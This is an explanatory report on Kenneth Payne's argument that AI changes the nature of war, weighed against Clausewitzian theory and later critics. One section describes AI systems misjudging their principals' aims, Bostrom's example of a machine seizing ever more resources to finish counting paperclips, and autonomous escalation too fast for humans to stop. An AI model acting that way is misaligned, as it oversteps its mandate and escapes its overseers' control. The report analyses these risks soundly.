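# Kenneth Payne's argument that artificial intelligence changes the nature of war

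## What is the difference between war's nature and its character?

Military writers commonly separate the nature of war from its character. The nature of war is what makes it war: violence between opposing wills, under political direction and full of uncertainty. The character of war is how people fight in a given time and place, which depends on technology, law, culture and society. Strategists generally hold that war's character changes while its nature stays the same, an idea they usually credit to Carl von Clausewitz (1780–1831), the Prussian officer who wrote *On War*.

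Kenneth Payne thinks that artificial intelligence (AI) breaks this rule. He is Professor of Strategy at King's College London, where he researches political psychology and strategic studies (King's College London, *Professor Kenneth Payne*). He also advises the UK Parliament's Defence Committee on AI (RUSI, a London defence institute, *Professor Kenneth Payne*). In *Strategy, Evolution, and War* (2018), he argues that AI will transform the nature of war because it changes the psychology behind decisions about violence, which until now only humans have made. His later book *I, Warbot* (2021) covers the near-future battlefield and whether machines could become creative strategists.

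### Clausewitz's account of war

Clausewitz compares war to a match between two wrestlers. Each uses physical force to throw the other, so that the loser can no longer resist and has to accept the winner's will. He describes war as the same duel on a larger scale, "an act of force to compel our enemy to do our will". A belligerent's object is to impose its will, and force is the means by which it tries to make the enemy powerless.

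In pure logic, the duel escalates until both sides reach the extreme, because each must respond to the other's increases in effort. Simpson (2017), in *Clausewitz's Theory of War and Victory in Contemporary Conflict*, gives Clausewitz's reasons why real wars stop short of this. The political stakes may not justify a maximum effort. Belligerents usually cannot, or will not, commit all their forces to one decisive act. Defeat is never final, commanders know too little about the enemy, and the side that expects to gain from waiting may refuse battle. Real wars therefore range from near-total destruction to two armies that do little more than watch each other.

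Where a war falls on the scale depends heavily on what the belligerents want from it. Clausewitz calls war an instrument of policy because governments use force for a purpose, and that purpose continues to shape how hard they fight. Echevarria (2003) points out in *Globalization and the Nature of War* that Clausewitz's word *Politik* covers both policy and politics, and that he applied it to the raids of the Tartar tribes as well as to Napoleon's campaigns. His claim is therefore not limited to modern states with worked-out plans.

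Clausewitz's account also includes friction, his name for everything that makes real war differ from war on paper, such as danger, exhaustion, error and bad luck. A battalion given one hour to reach a bridge may take three because it has rained and a messenger has lost his way. The account also includes the trinity, three tendencies at work in every war: passion and enmity, chance and probability, and subordination to policy and reason. He linked passion mainly with the people, chance with the commander and the army, and policy with the government, though soldiers also hate and governments also act irrationally. The mixture differs from war to war, so Clausewitz wanted a theory that took in all three tendencies without fixing their proportions, like an object suspended between three magnets.

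### From two natures to "nature" and "character"

According to Echevarria, Clausewitz followed a German philosophical tradition in which a phenomenon has both an objective and a subjective nature, a slightly different division from the one his modern readers make. War's objective nature is what all wars share, namely violence, friction, chance and uncertainty. Its subjective nature is what makes each war particular, including the armies, their doctrines and weapons, and whether they fight on land, at sea or in the air. A naval campaign and a siege differ in their subjective nature, for example, but in both, people act on poor information and may die through bad luck.

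In this scheme, both halves are "nature", and each affects the other. A new weapon can raise or lower a war's violence or uncertainty. Political motives, in turn, can keep a weapon out of use. Echevarria's example is the treaties by which the United States and the Soviet Union tried to prevent escalation to nuclear war.

The terms "nature" and "character" came to be used as they are now during a dispute among American defence experts. In the 1990s, believers in a "Revolution in Military Affairs" predicted that information technology would lift the fog of war, at least for one side, and so change war's nature. Echevarria (2008), in *Dueling Natures*, recounts how advocates of air power took up this claim while advocates of land and sea power resisted it. Budgets were at stake, since a country that could count on one-sided wars would not need large reserves. The two camps compromised by agreeing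 that war has a fixed nature and a changing character, which let the first camp keep its claim of a revolution and the second its case for large reserves.

Echevarria calls this middle ground illusory because English dictionaries treat "nature" and "character" as near-synonyms. That objection is weak, because a discipline can give ordinary words technical meanings, and strategists have done so here. The historical objection is stronger. Simpson notes that writers often attribute the distinction to Clausewitz, who did not use "nature" in this way. Clausewitz thought a chameleon was too weak a comparison for war, because war's nature (*Natur* in his German) changes somewhat in every actual war. Michael Howard and Peter Paret's widely used translation renders *Natur* here as "characteristics", so English readers can miss that Clausewitz thought war's nature could vary.

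Simpson thinks Clausewitz used "the nature of war" to mean the abstract, escalating duel, and that the trinity is the set of forces that modify the duel in practice. But most people who now argue about the nature of war mean the trinity and friction, and the argument about AI follows their usage.

Under the modern distinction, the tank changed war's character but not its nature. In the First World War, infantry who attacked across open ground into machine-gun fire died in huge numbers. Tanks gave them a way across, and armies later built new tactics and whole formations around the tank. But crews still feared burning to death, engines still failed at the wrong moment, and governments still sent tanks into battle for political reasons. Payne (2018) agrees. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an article for the journal *Survival*, he lists gunpowder, steam, rifles and tanks as inventions that changed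 the character of war but left higher principles, such as the value of surprise, much as they were.

### Can the nature of war change at all?

On the strict reading, every invention will, like the tank, change war's character but not its nature. Hoffman quotes two prominent defenders of this reading in *Will War's Nature Change in the Seventh Military Revolution?* (2017). The strategist Colin Gray saw a unity in all strategic experience and wrote that "nothing essential changes in the nature and function" of strategy and war. The historian Williamson Murray argued that no amount of computing power can anticipate how an enemy will adapt.

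Murray argues that uncertainty comes from an opponent who thinks, and that better sensors do not stop the opponent from thinking. This is a claim about the world, so evidence could in principle count against it. Others have defended the strict reading as a matter of definition, arguing that if war's nature changed, it would no longer be war. Whatever machines did to armed conflict, a defender of this version could refuse to call the result war. That makes it hard to refute, but it also means we can learn little about AI from it.

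Echevarria (2017), in *War's Changing Character and Varying Nature*, reads Clausewitz more loosely. On this reading, the tendencies inside war can shift "in intensity, proportion, and relative role", so war changes more deeply than a chameleon, which changes only its colour. Echevarria finds support for this in Clausewitz's papers. *On War* describes the nature of war as composite and variable. In two documents of 1812 and 1813, which he drafted for a group of Prussian officers, Clausewitz went further and declared that the French Revolution had changed the nature of war. Before the Revolution, kings had fought with moderation, like duellists settling an affront. After the mass levy of 1793, French armies filled with citizens who fought with a new enthusiasm, and Napoleon could use them to annihilate opposing armies where earlier commanders had manoeuvred for advantage.

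Clausewitz's account of eighteenth-century war is too neat. The Seven Years' War of 1756–63 was not gentlemanly, and Echevarria cites Frederick the Great's own figure of about 853,000 deaths across Europe. But this mistake does not change what Clausewitz meant by "nature". He was willing to say that war's nature had changed when popular passion came to play a much larger part in it, even though chance and policy were still part of it too.

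Echevarria overreaches when he attacks the strict reading. He argues in *Dueling Natures* that if war's nature never changed, all wars would have to follow one pattern, and if one war escalated, every war would. But things that share a nature can behave differently. Some rivers flood, for example, while others run dry. He then offers his opponents a better statement of their view, which is that certain tendencies appear in every war but vary in strength, sometimes wildly. Stated this way, the strict and loose readings match on most of the facts, but differ over whether a large enough shift in strength should be called a change of nature.

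In 2017 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, told an AI conference that he had "sinned" because he, like Payne, was coming to believe that AI would alter the nature of war as well as the way armies wage it. Breaking Defense's *War Without Fear* (2017) reports his reasons. Following Clausewitz, Work described war's nature as a collision of will, fear, uncertainty and chance, and he asked how fear works when much of the action is between unmanned systems. He expected learning machines to give more commanders *coup d'oeil*, the quick intuitive grasp of a battle that Clausewitz looked for in a great general. He also expected surprise to become endemic, because analysts can guess at a new Russian tank's abilities from a parade on Red Square but can't tell how good a rival's AI is until it is used in combat.

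### Three meanings of a changed nature

In his announcement, Work did not specify what would have to happen for him to be right. Hoffman, who expects war's essence to survive AI, asks whether a central tendency must vanish or whether a change of degree is enough. Payne's argument requires a third possibility. This report separates the three possibilities into tests only to distinguish the writers' claims, and none of the writers uses this division.

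Under an elimination test, war's nature changes only if an element of the trinity disappears. This would happen if nobody on either side felt enmity, if perfect information abolished chance, or if the fighting had no political purpose. The 1990s promise to lift the fog of war came close to claiming such a change, and the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq discredited it. Echevarria doubts that any new weapon or method could remove violence or uncertainty entirely. Anyone who did find a case would again face the objection that fighting without enmity, chance or purpose is by definition not war, and if that objection is sound, no case could pass the test.

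Under a proportion test, war's nature changes if its elements change in weight. The French Revolution passes this test by Clausewitz's account. Globalisation passes it by Echevarria's, since he found that it gave political leaders closer control over operations, let them mobilise hostility faster and over a wider area, and might well increase the role of chance. He still concluded that war remained essentially Clausewitzian. Most of Work's reasons also belong under this test, because less fear and a different kind of uncertainty are matters of degree. AI would almost certainly pass, but so do many other developments, so passing would not make AI the exception that Payne takes it to be.

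One way to test whether war's nature has changed is to look for an essential feature outside Clausewitz's trinity of enmity, chance and policy. All past wars may have shared a feature that Clausewitz had no reason to list, because he had never seen a war without it. If that feature is essential to war and a technology removes it, war's nature changes even if the trinity remains. Payne proposes the "psychological essence" of strategy as this feature, meaning that evolved, embodied and encultured human minds have always made strategy.

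In an interview with Carnegie Council (2021), Payne separated two senses of war's nature. The first is violence between groups of humans, involving emotion and chance, which he expected to last for a long time. The second includes how belligerents make decisions, which he thought AI would change. He also said that AI could unbalance the relation between armed forces, government and society. A follower of Echevarria might well call that a change of nature under the proportion test, but Payne counted it as a change of character, which suggests that he does not want to rest his argument on the easier case.

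Simpson leaves some room for the kind of feature Payne needs. He thinks the trinity applies to every war but does not cover everything that shapes one, and he names law, religion, culture, economics and robotics among the forces outside it. But he treats these as sources of a war's character, and Payne has to show that his feature is part of war's nature. A feature can belong to every past war without being essential to war. For example, every army moved overland by human or animal muscle until the railways came, yet Payne counts steam as a change in war's character. The dispute over AI depends first on which test a writer applies. Under the hidden-feature test, it depends on whether human decision-making is part of what war is or only part of how people have waged it so far.

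## Why does Payne think AI changes war's nature?

Payne defines strategy as "the purposeful use of violence for political ends". T. Greer, who reviewed two of his books in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Psychology of Strategy & Strategy, Evolution, and War* (2018), notes that the definition is wide enough to include chimpanzees. That width suits Payne, who wants to know what kind of mind makes strategy and where such minds came from. His argument, which he sets out mainly in *Strategy, Evolution, and War* and in his *Survival* article, has five steps:

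1. Strategy is a matter of psychology, because people who use violence for political ends have to judge risks, intentions and resolve.
2. Evolution shaped the minds that make these judgements, partly through the threat of war.
3. Earlier weapons changed how people fought but left the same kind of mind in charge of strategy.
4. AI has neither a living body nor an upbringing in a human society, and its way of reaching decisions did not evolve as ours did.
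5. Therefore, when AI shapes strategy, strategy loses the psychological essence that it has always had.

This conclusion is about strategy, and Payne says in the article that AI may earn the label "revolutionary" there. Payne's claim in the book that AI changes war's nature also depends on the premise that human decision-making is part of what war is. Payne does not argue for that premise in the article.

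### How war may have shaped the mind

In *Strategy Evolves from Apes to Artificial Intelligence*, an Oxford talk on his research for the book, Payne describes how chimpanzees raid neighbouring groups. They typically attack at odds of about ten to one, and retreat silently if they can't outnumber their victims. He explains the value of numbers with the laws of Frederick Lanchester, who modelled combat mathematically in 1916. When everyone can attack everyone, a side's fighting power grows with the square of its numbers. If 20 fighters meet 10 equally good ones in a melee, the larger side should have about 17 left when the last of the 10 falls (the square root of 20² − 10²). In a series of duels, it would have only about 10 left.

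Payne argues that this advantage pushed early humans into larger groups. Primate species with a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain, live in larger groups, and the pattern predicts groups of about 150 for humans. People in such groups had to cooperate with non-relatives, notice who was shirking, and work out what others were thinking. This last ability, which psychologists call theory of mind, helps a strategist predict and deceive an enemy.

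Payne also describes a 2014 experiment in which chimpanzees played a guessing game. One player won by matching the other's choice, and the other won by avoiding a match. The chimpanzees came very close to the mathematically best way of playing, and humans did worse. Payne thinks the humans were trying to read their opponents' minds, while the chimpanzees just responded to the rewards. If he is right, human strategy is one of several ways of thinking, and a player can do well without it.

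Greer finds the evidence for early war thin. Signs of war are common from the Mesolithic, which began around the end of the last ice age, but much rarer from the Pleistocene, the far longer period in which humans evolved. The anthropologist Douglas Fry has listed 70 societies without violent conflict between groups. In other surveys, 10–15% of foraging societies had no experience of war when anthropologists first met them. In his talk, Payne cites a foraging community in 1840s California with 1,450 violent deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 0.33 battle deaths per 100,000 worldwide in 2007. But we can learn little from a community of the 1840s about life 100,000 years earlier.

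Greer also asks why anyone would risk death for people who were not close kin, when they could hang back and share in the victory. Payne answers that frequent war weeded out groups that tolerated shirkers. This answer holds only if war was frequent, which is the point in dispute.

Most of Payne's argument would stand even if war did little to shape the human mind, because his contrast with AI requires only that humans have a biological history that machines lack. Greer agrees that the larger framework survives. His doubts about culture are more damaging, because psychologists have done little to compare populations, and some of Payne's findings may describe only Western minds. Greer cites research suggesting that optimism bias, the tendency to overrate one's chances, takes a different form in East Asian populations. Payne can reply that his phrase "evolved, embodied and encultured" allows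 for such differences. But the more people's biases vary, the less his "essence" contains, until it means little more than that humans made the decisions.

Greer also complains that Payne offers no hypotheses or model that would put his ideas on a surer scientific footing. Payne concedes in the book that there are "difficulties" in robustly establishing how psychology shapes strategy. Without a model of human strategy, it is hard to say how far a machine's strategy would differ, which weakens Payne's forecast about AI.

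### Why nuclear weapons do not count

According to a review from NDU Press (2019), Payne follows strategy from the armoured infantry of ancient Greece to the nuclear age and finds that technology never changed its psychological foundation. Nuclear weapons are the most obvious challenge to that finding. The American strategist Bernard Brodie reportedly said, on hearing about the atomic bomb, that everything he had written was obsolete. Payne disagrees, because leaders with nuclear weapons were still trying to use violence, or the threat of it, for a purpose and with poor information.

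The political scientist Robert Jervis made a more detailed case for a nuclear revolution. Conventional defences work mainly by denial, which means stopping attackers from getting what they want, while nuclear weapons work by threatening punishment. Once both superpowers had arsenals that could survive a first strike, the loser of even a limited war could annihilate the winner, and nobody could be sure that a limited war would stay limited. Jervis concluded that war between nuclear powers had become extremely unlikely.

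Payne replies that states threatened retaliation long before 1945, and that nuclear powers still practise denial when they harden and conceal their missiles. Both claims are true, but they don't answer Jervis's point that a losing side had never before been able to destroy the victor. Payne's better reply is that nuclear deterrence worked through fear, guesses about the enemy and worry about mistakes, so it depended on human psychology as much as earlier strategy had. Even this reply persuades only those who agree that a revolution in war requires a change in the kind of mind that makes the decisions. By that standard, a weapon that killed everyone would not be revolutionary as long as a human chose to use it. Jervis judged nuclear weapons by how they changed relations between states.

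Payne's main example of the human element is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Some American theorists had hoped to make nuclear strategy rational through game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices. President Kennedy and his advisers deliberated carefully during the crisis, but the tapes of their meetings show people working through confusion and fear. Kennedy told his aides not to push the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, into a corner, as Payne recounts in the Carnegie Council interview. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the US Air Force, wanted to invade Cuba. Kennedy asked how Khrushchev would respond, and LeMay said Khrushchev would do nothing. But the Soviets had tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba, and Payne thinks they would probably have used them.

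Payne concludes that human psychology is not always a weakness in strategy, and that AI could remove the emotion, which game theory failed to do. But the Cuban missile crisis shows only that fear and empathy served Kennedy well, not that they reliably restrain leaders. LeMay, who urged an attack, had an evolved human mind too. Payne accepts that human biases became a grave threat once people had nuclear weapons, and argues only that we cannot assume AI would be safer.

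### Attack, defence and loss aversion

Clausewitz held that defence is stronger than attack. Payne thinks part of the reason is loss aversion, the human tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. Defenders fight to keep what they have, so they fight harder than attackers who want something new. He argues that AI is not loss-averse and would therefore shift the advantage towards the attacker.

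As an invented example, suppose that two states both value a province at 10 points, and that humans count every loss double, including losses from fighting. A human attacker will accept at most 5 points of losses to take the province, because those losses feel like 10. A human defender will accept up to 10 to keep it, because losing the province would feel like losing 20, and so would 10 points of losses from fighting. A machine that weighs gains and losses equally will accept up to 10 in either case.

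| Who decides | Most it will pay to take the province | Most it will pay to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Human (losses count double) | 5 | 10 |
| Machine (losses count once) | 10 | 10 |

In this example, the defender's advantage disappears when a machine decides for the attacker, whether a human or a machine decides for the defender. If only the defender uses a machine, the advantage stays the same. AI would therefore favour attack by making attackers more determined without making defenders less determined.

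Loss aversion can explain only part of the defence's strength, since walls and rivers protect a defender whether a human or an AI is in command. Payne also makes an argument that doesn't depend on psychology, which is that the attacker has the initiative, and with mature AI that alone might be enough to overwhelm a defence. He accepts, though, that defenders can use AI's speed too.

Payne's claim that AI lacks loss aversion is less certain than he suggests. A government that hates to lose territory could build that preference into a machine's goals. Language models, which learn from human writing, also show some human-like biases about risk.

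### The gap between machines and their principals

Payne worries that AI will try to serve its owners but misjudge what they want. This concerns him more than AI turning on them, which he does not expect any time soon. Social scientists call this the principal–agent problem, in which someone who acts for you (the agent) may not do what you (the principal) want. Armies already face it. Under the British military's philosophy of "mission command", commanders say what they want to achieve and leave subordinates to decide how. Commanders can use empathy and imagination to predict what a human subordinate will do, but these are a poor guide to what a machine will do.

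In the *Survival* article, Payne says the main danger is the gap between how an AI solves a problem and how its principals would solve it with the same speed, precision and brainpower. One cause is a badly specified goal. In his Oxford talk, Payne borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a very capable machine assigned to count 100 paperclips. Its owners only want to know that there are roughly 100, but the machine can never be completely certain of its count, so it keeps counting and takes over more and more resources to continue.

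A more careful instruction might prevent that mistake, but sometimes the people giving it have no settled goal. Payne thinks people often discover what they want, and how badly they want it, only after the fighting starts. An insult to a country's prestige, for example, can make its leaders fight harder for something they had cared little about. Greer describes a memo from Payne's earlier book on the Vietnam War, in which an American official attributed 70% of the reason for escalation to avoiding humiliation. The rest was about keeping Vietnam out of Chinese hands and helping the South Vietnamese. A machine instructed to pursue only those last two goals would not have accounted for most of the motive.

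Such a machine could act on what its principals wanted at the outset, what they want now, or its own estimate of what would suit the future they might want. Payne points out that these three bases for action could lead it to attack different targets. He also fears escalation, because a machine that misjudged the political aims that limit real wars might not be restrained by them. It might escalate to protect its side's credibility, following rules set before the crisis, too quickly for anyone to stop it.

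One remedy is for a human to approve each decision. Summarising part of a paper he wrote with Kareem Ayoub, Payne (2015) says in *Artificial Intelligence versus mission command* that this is fine when there is time, because it is better to lose a robot than to kill the wrong people. But he considers pausing for guidance a poor strategy against an enemy whose machines respond at once. He also opposes a ban on autonomous weapons, because he expects adversaries not to cooperate and thinks the technology changes too fast for agreed definitions.

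The gap is a serious danger, but it is weaker evidence that AI changes war's nature, because it existed long before AI. In the age of sail, a government could take months to correct a distant admiral's orders, and its aims could change in the meantime. With AI, the gap opens faster and is harder to predict.

### Adviser, weapon or strategist?

How much AI changes strategy depends on what people use it for. An AI adviser, which Payne calls an "oracle", could test accepted wisdom and find an enemy's weak points without groupthink or excessive optimism, but a human would still make the decision. A tactical AI weapon would manoeuvre and choose targets within limits that humans set. An AI that made strategic decisions would judge what a war was worth, when to escalate and when to stop.

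By his own standards, Payne's full thesis requires AI to make strategic decisions, not just advise on them. According to a review from Air University Press, he thinks writing came close to changing the foundations of strategy because it let people store some of their thinking outside their heads. In the Oxford talk, he even calls writing a first example of artificial intelligence. If writing left strategy's psychological essence in place, an AI that only gives advice should too. Major Aaron Cross, who reviewed the book for the US Air Force journal *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, makes a similar point about a future hybrid of human and machine, which would still have a biologically evolved consciousness.

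An AI adviser could still have far more influence than a book. Payne notes that an F-35 pilot fires the missile but chooses the target using information the aircraft's software has processed. If political leaders could choose only from a machine's options, and had no time to question them, they would make the formal decision but contribute much less of the judgement.

Tactical weapons can affect strategy without making strategic decisions. For example, shoals of underwater robots might find the submarines that carry a country's nuclear missiles, and so threaten its ability to retaliate. But many older weapons had strategic effects too. For tactical AI to support Payne's thesis, its decisions would have to add up to a strategic choice that no human made. He suggests how this might happen when he warns that automatic responses to fast-moving threats could start a war by accident, much as trading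 algorithms have caused sudden swings in financial markets.

### Did Payne change his mind?

In *Strategy, creativity and artificial intelligence* (2016), Payne wrote that AI would be good at strategy, "but not yet, or any time soon". DeepMind's program AlphaGo had just beaten a champion at the board game Go with moves that astonished experts. Payne attributed this to calculation in a highly structured game, and thought strategy needed a kind of creativity that AI lacked. He expected AI to acquire that creativity eventually, and thought that a conscious machine's experience would be radically different from ours because of its different origins. In the 2018 article, he put less emphasis on consciousness and argued that AI could transform strategy well before machines had motives of their own.

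In *I, Warbot*, Payne still doubted that AI could make strategy. He drew on Margaret Boden's distinction between three kinds of creativity, which are exploring known possibilities, combining ideas in new ways, and transforming the problem itself. Salisbury (2021) explains in *Warbots* that, in Payne's account, AI falls short because strategy needs the transformational kind. Her example is a chess program that would be useless at Go. This fits the specialised systems of the time better than the general-purpose language models that followed.

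Hoffman (2023), in *Four Battlegrounds and I, Warbot*, reads *I, Warbot* as saying that autonomous systems are unlikely to change the nature of war. He quotes Payne's statement that "war will remain something that is done by and to humans", even if machines make more of the tactical decisions. This is compatible with the 2018 book's claim that AI changes war's nature, although it sounds like a retreat. Humans could go on fighting and suffering in wars while machines made more of the decisions. In the Carnegie Council interview, from the same year as *I, Warbot*, Payne still applied the claim to decision-making.

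Payne therefore kept the claim, but his forecast made it harder to defend. In the interview, he expected humans to have a role in strategy for the rest of his lifetime, because AI struggles with questions such as what an enemy intends or what one wants. He thought AI might take over tactical decisions, and perhaps the operational ones that link battles together, but that humans would come in at a "firebreak" somewhere below the strategic level. If the firebreak holds, human minds will still make strategy, and its psychological essence will survive. Payne would then have to argue either that tactical decisions are part of war's nature or that the firebreak will eventually fail.

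A war game Payne described in the interview suggests how it might come under pressure. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, ran a tabletop exercise about a crisis in East Asia between China and the United States with its allies. Human players imagined that both sides had autonomous systems at the strategic level. As Payne remembered it, the players escalated quickly because each side assumed the other was more willing to let its machines escalate. As far as he knew, no computers took part, so the game is evidence only of how people expect machines to behave. But that expectation alone could make leaders act early, or hand machines decisions they would rather keep.

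## What do other strategists answer?

Payne's conclusion depends on the claims that machines will come to make strategic decisions and that human decision-making is part of war's nature. Most of his critics dispute one of these claims. Some think machines can't make such decisions, or that governments won't let them. Others think war would keep its nature even if machines made more of the decisions. A few accept that its nature could change, but only with AI much more advanced than Payne's argument requires.

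### Can a machine command?

Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, criticise Payne by name. They argue that machine learning cannot reproduce how commanders reason. Machine learning relies on induction, which extends patterns from past cases to new ones, but command requires abduction, which infers the best explanation for a set of facts. Hunter and Bowen hold that more data and computing power will not make machine learning capable of abduction, in tactics or in strategy.

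Suppose an army has brought bridging equipment to a river ten times and crossed within two days each time. When the equipment arrives again, induction predicts another crossing. But this time no fuel or ammunition has followed, and the engineers are working in plain view. An intelligence officer might infer that the enemy wants to be seen and that the real attack will come elsewhere, even though none of the ten earlier cases was a feint.

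One of their criticisms is that Payne calls some aspects of war less "bounded" than others but later treats war as unbounded. The difference matters because a program can master chess, which has fixed rules and a limited set of moves, and still fail at an activity that has neither. Some of Payne's wording is loose, but he made much the same contrast when he explained why success at Go did not make AlphaGo a strategist.

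They also complain that Payne mentions Kurt Gödel's and Alan Turing's proofs about the limits of mathematics without explaining how AI would overcome them. In their view, the biggest hurdle is undecidability, which means that no program can answer certain questions correctly in every case. They cite a proof that the card game Magic: The Gathering is undecidable, so no program can always work out who will win. This objection would count against human generals too, since nobody has shown that people can answer undecidable questions either. And a general needs only a good enough decision in the war at hand, not a method that works in every possible war.

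Hunter and Bowen aimed their argument at "narrow" AI, which does one kind of task. They dismissed general AI as science fiction and said no known research programme could lead to it. That judgement now looks wrong, because in late 2026 a single language model can write software, work on unsolved mathematics and draft a military plan. Given the river example, it can suggest a feint and list what a reconnaissance patrol should look for, which is abduction in the ordinary sense. A model may acquire this ability by finding patterns in text, but how a system learned doesn't determine what it can do, since evolution produced minds that reason abductively through trial and error.

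A weaker version of their argument is still plausible, namely that models may reason badly when a war has little precedent or when an enemy plants false evidence. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, offer some evidence from a July 2025 exercise for US Army strategists. The students had to propose American policy after a Chinese cyber-attack, with help from Donovan, a system running OpenAI's GPT-4o. Neither the students nor Donovan brought up Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf attribute this to the machine's inability to reason abductively, since nothing in the scenario mentioned Taiwan.

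But Taiwan is a standard topic in American writing about conflict with China, so raising it did not require a new idea. The students, who can reason abductively, missed it too. The exercise shows that Donovan was unhelpful that day, but it does not show that it lacked abductive reasoning. GPT-4o is also far behind the best models of late 2026, and Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal.

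Payne's premises also allow the reply that a machine could make strategy without reasoning as people do, just as the chimpanzees apparently did well at the guessing game without reading minds. If Hunter and Bowen are right that machines reason differently from commanders, that would support Payne's claim that machine strategy would be a different kind of strategy. The difference would count against him only if it kept machines out of command altogether.

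### Who supplies the judgement?

Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay reach a milder conclusion in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). They argue from economics that when something gets cheaper, the things people use with it become more valuable. AI makes prediction (using data to fill in missing information) cheaper. To use a prediction well, people also need good data and judgement (deciding what the possible outcomes are worth). Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect AI to make humans more important in war.

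For example, suppose software estimates an 80% chance that a building is an enemy headquarters and a 20% chance that it is full of civilians. Someone still has to decide whether the target is worth that risk, and has to do so a hundred times a day if the software produces that many estimates.

Goldfarb and Lindsay also doubt that success in simulations carries over to combat. In 2020 an AI pilot beat a human F-16 pilot in simulated dogfights, and many writers took this as a sign of things to come. But according to Hunter and Bowen, Goldfarb and Lindsay point out that a simpler threat fooled the program after it had become used to complex ones.

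Payne can agree that judgement matters, because his worry about the gap between machines and the people they act for is about judgement. From his premises, he could also object that Goldfarb and Lindsay show that someone has to supply judgement, but not that a person will be able to do so in time. A government facing machines that strike within seconds would have to decide in advance what it was willing to risk. If Payne is right that people often discover what they want only after the fighting starts, many governments would decide wrongly.

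### What do armed forces let AI decide?

So far, armed forces have used AI in command mostly for advice. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental planning tool from the US Army Research Laboratory. A commander and staff describe the mission in text and images, and a language model proposes courses of action within seconds. The commander and staff can ask for changes before the commander approves a plan. The tool then simulates the plan and scores it, adding 10 points for destroying an enemy unit or taking key terrain and subtracting 10 for losing a unit or retreating. It also counts casualties on both sides. COA-GPT can produce dozens of plans, while a human staff usually has time to compare only two or three.

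Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, objects that these scores leave out friction. He compares them to the body counts that the Pentagon used to measure progress in Vietnam. Units exaggerated those counts, and in a later study only 2% of American commanders thought them an effective measure. But people chose COA-GPT's scores and could choose better ones, so his objection applies more to crude measures of success than to machine planning. It also fits Payne's concern about machines that pursue badly specified goals.

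AI has gone further in targeting. Gallitelli reports that American brigades using Project Maven, an AI targeting system, matched the targeting performance of the 2003 Iraq War with 20 soldiers instead of 2,000. The Hoover Institution describes Ukrainian, Russian and Israeli forces using AI to find targets, and warns that human oversight is becoming difficult in some cases and impossible in others. Such systems can do much of the work of deciding whom to strike, but they do not decide whether to go to war or what a war is worth.

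Morton, in *Artificial Intelligence Changing the Nature of War*, thinks politicians are unlikely to cede control to machines. Payne expected something similar, predicting a "firebreak" below the strategic level. But people can lose control of a decision without agreeing to hand it over. In a second US Army War College game that Wilcox and Metcalf observed in July 2025, one team asked Donovan for a plan early in the game. The plan looked sound but did not account for limited resources, and the players took thirty minutes to notice. Even then, one of them deferred to it because "the machine said it was okay". The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

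According to *From Reliability to Fit*, an article from the US Army War College, operators can in principle verify whether a machine identified an enemy vehicle correctly, and retrain it if it did not, but they cannot check a campaign plan this way before someone acts on it. In *Fighting with Data*, Pfaff (2026) argues that AI command systems speed up existing staff work and also redistribute thinking across a network of people and machines. If so, asking whether a machine advises or decides may miss much of its influence.

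Wilcox and Metcalf want officers to think a problem through before they consult AI, and to stop using it when they no longer understand their own plan. Their advice draws on the idea of a "military centaur", a human planner who works with a machine, from Anthony King's *AI, Automation, and War* (2025). King expects AI to help staffs process information, not to replace commanders. He thinks the larger change is the growing partnership between armed forces and technology companies.

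This evidence counts against Payne's full thesis, at least for now. By his own standard, an AI that only gives advice doesn't change strategy's psychological essence. The War College game supports his weaker point that an adviser can shape a decision that is formally someone else's. But staffs deferred to confident human advisers long before AI, and the team in the game eventually found the flaw.

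### Would war keep its nature anyway?

Hoffman did not cite Payne in his 2017 article, but he examined how AI would affect each part of Clausewitz's trinity. He expects it to strengthen passion in some cases and weaken it in others. Governments can use AI to produce more propaganda and tailor it to individuals, stirring up or calming their own populations or those of their enemies. Robots may also make the public care less about a war, because fewer soldiers are at risk. Governments might then start wars over minor interests more readily and take longer to end them.

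Hoffman thinks chance would remain too. Machines don't get tired or frightened, so some of the friction in small-unit combat should disappear. But they break down, and a system that learns may learn something its owners did not intend. An enemy can also tamper with the data commanders rely on. Hoffman expects AI to add to a commander's intuition but rarely to replace it.

Policy is the hardest part of the trinity for Hoffman to defend. Cyber-attacks and hypersonic missiles may leave so little time that governments must delegate their responses in advance. Hoffman says this could weaken political direction, and he asks whether war's nature would then have changed. He answers that war will remain an instrument of policy as long as humans direct it, write the code, and field and maintain the machines.

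These roles are not equivalent. A mechanic who keeps a drone flying does not give a war its political purpose, and a programmer may write a rule years before the crisis in which a machine applies it. Only the people who direct the war keep it subordinate to policy, and Hoffman himself expects them to have less and less time to do so.

He concludes that AI will change war's nature in several ways, but that its essence as politically directed violence will endure. Hoffman and D'Amelio (2023) reconsidered the question after the arrival of generative AI in *AI's impact on war's enduring nature*. They also expect AI to affect war's nature to a degree but not to alter it substantially. This fits Echevarria's reading, in which the elements of war become more or less important but do not disappear.

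Payne, too, expects violence between human groups to continue, along with its emotion and chance. So he and Hoffman disagree more about whether human decision-making is part of war's nature than about passion and chance. Hoffman can show that the trinity survives, but war could still have an essential feature outside it.

*Ghost in the Machine* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues from history that when rivals have similar technology and are fighting for survival, they escalate until only large numbers of people can settle the outcome. If this is right, people will go on fighting and dying in major wars. But this argument also leaves open whether people or machines will decide how those wars are fought.

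Alloui-Cros (2022), who later became Payne's co-author, responds to him directly in *Does Artificial Intelligence Change the Nature of War?* He quotes Payne's warning about the gap between machines and their principals, and replies that the gap does little harm if strategists know about it and treat the machine's answers as suggestions. His model is chess, where the program AlphaZero combined familiar ideas in ways nobody had tried. Leading players studied its games and, he argues, became better chess strategists.

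He concludes that AI will make the human core of war easier to see. If machines handle the practical details, people can concentrate on politics, ethics and psychology, which he thinks are what war is about. He also claims that AI cannot understand dissent or calculate the will to resist. He offers little support for this, and a machine might not need to feel loyalty to predict whether a population will keep fighting.

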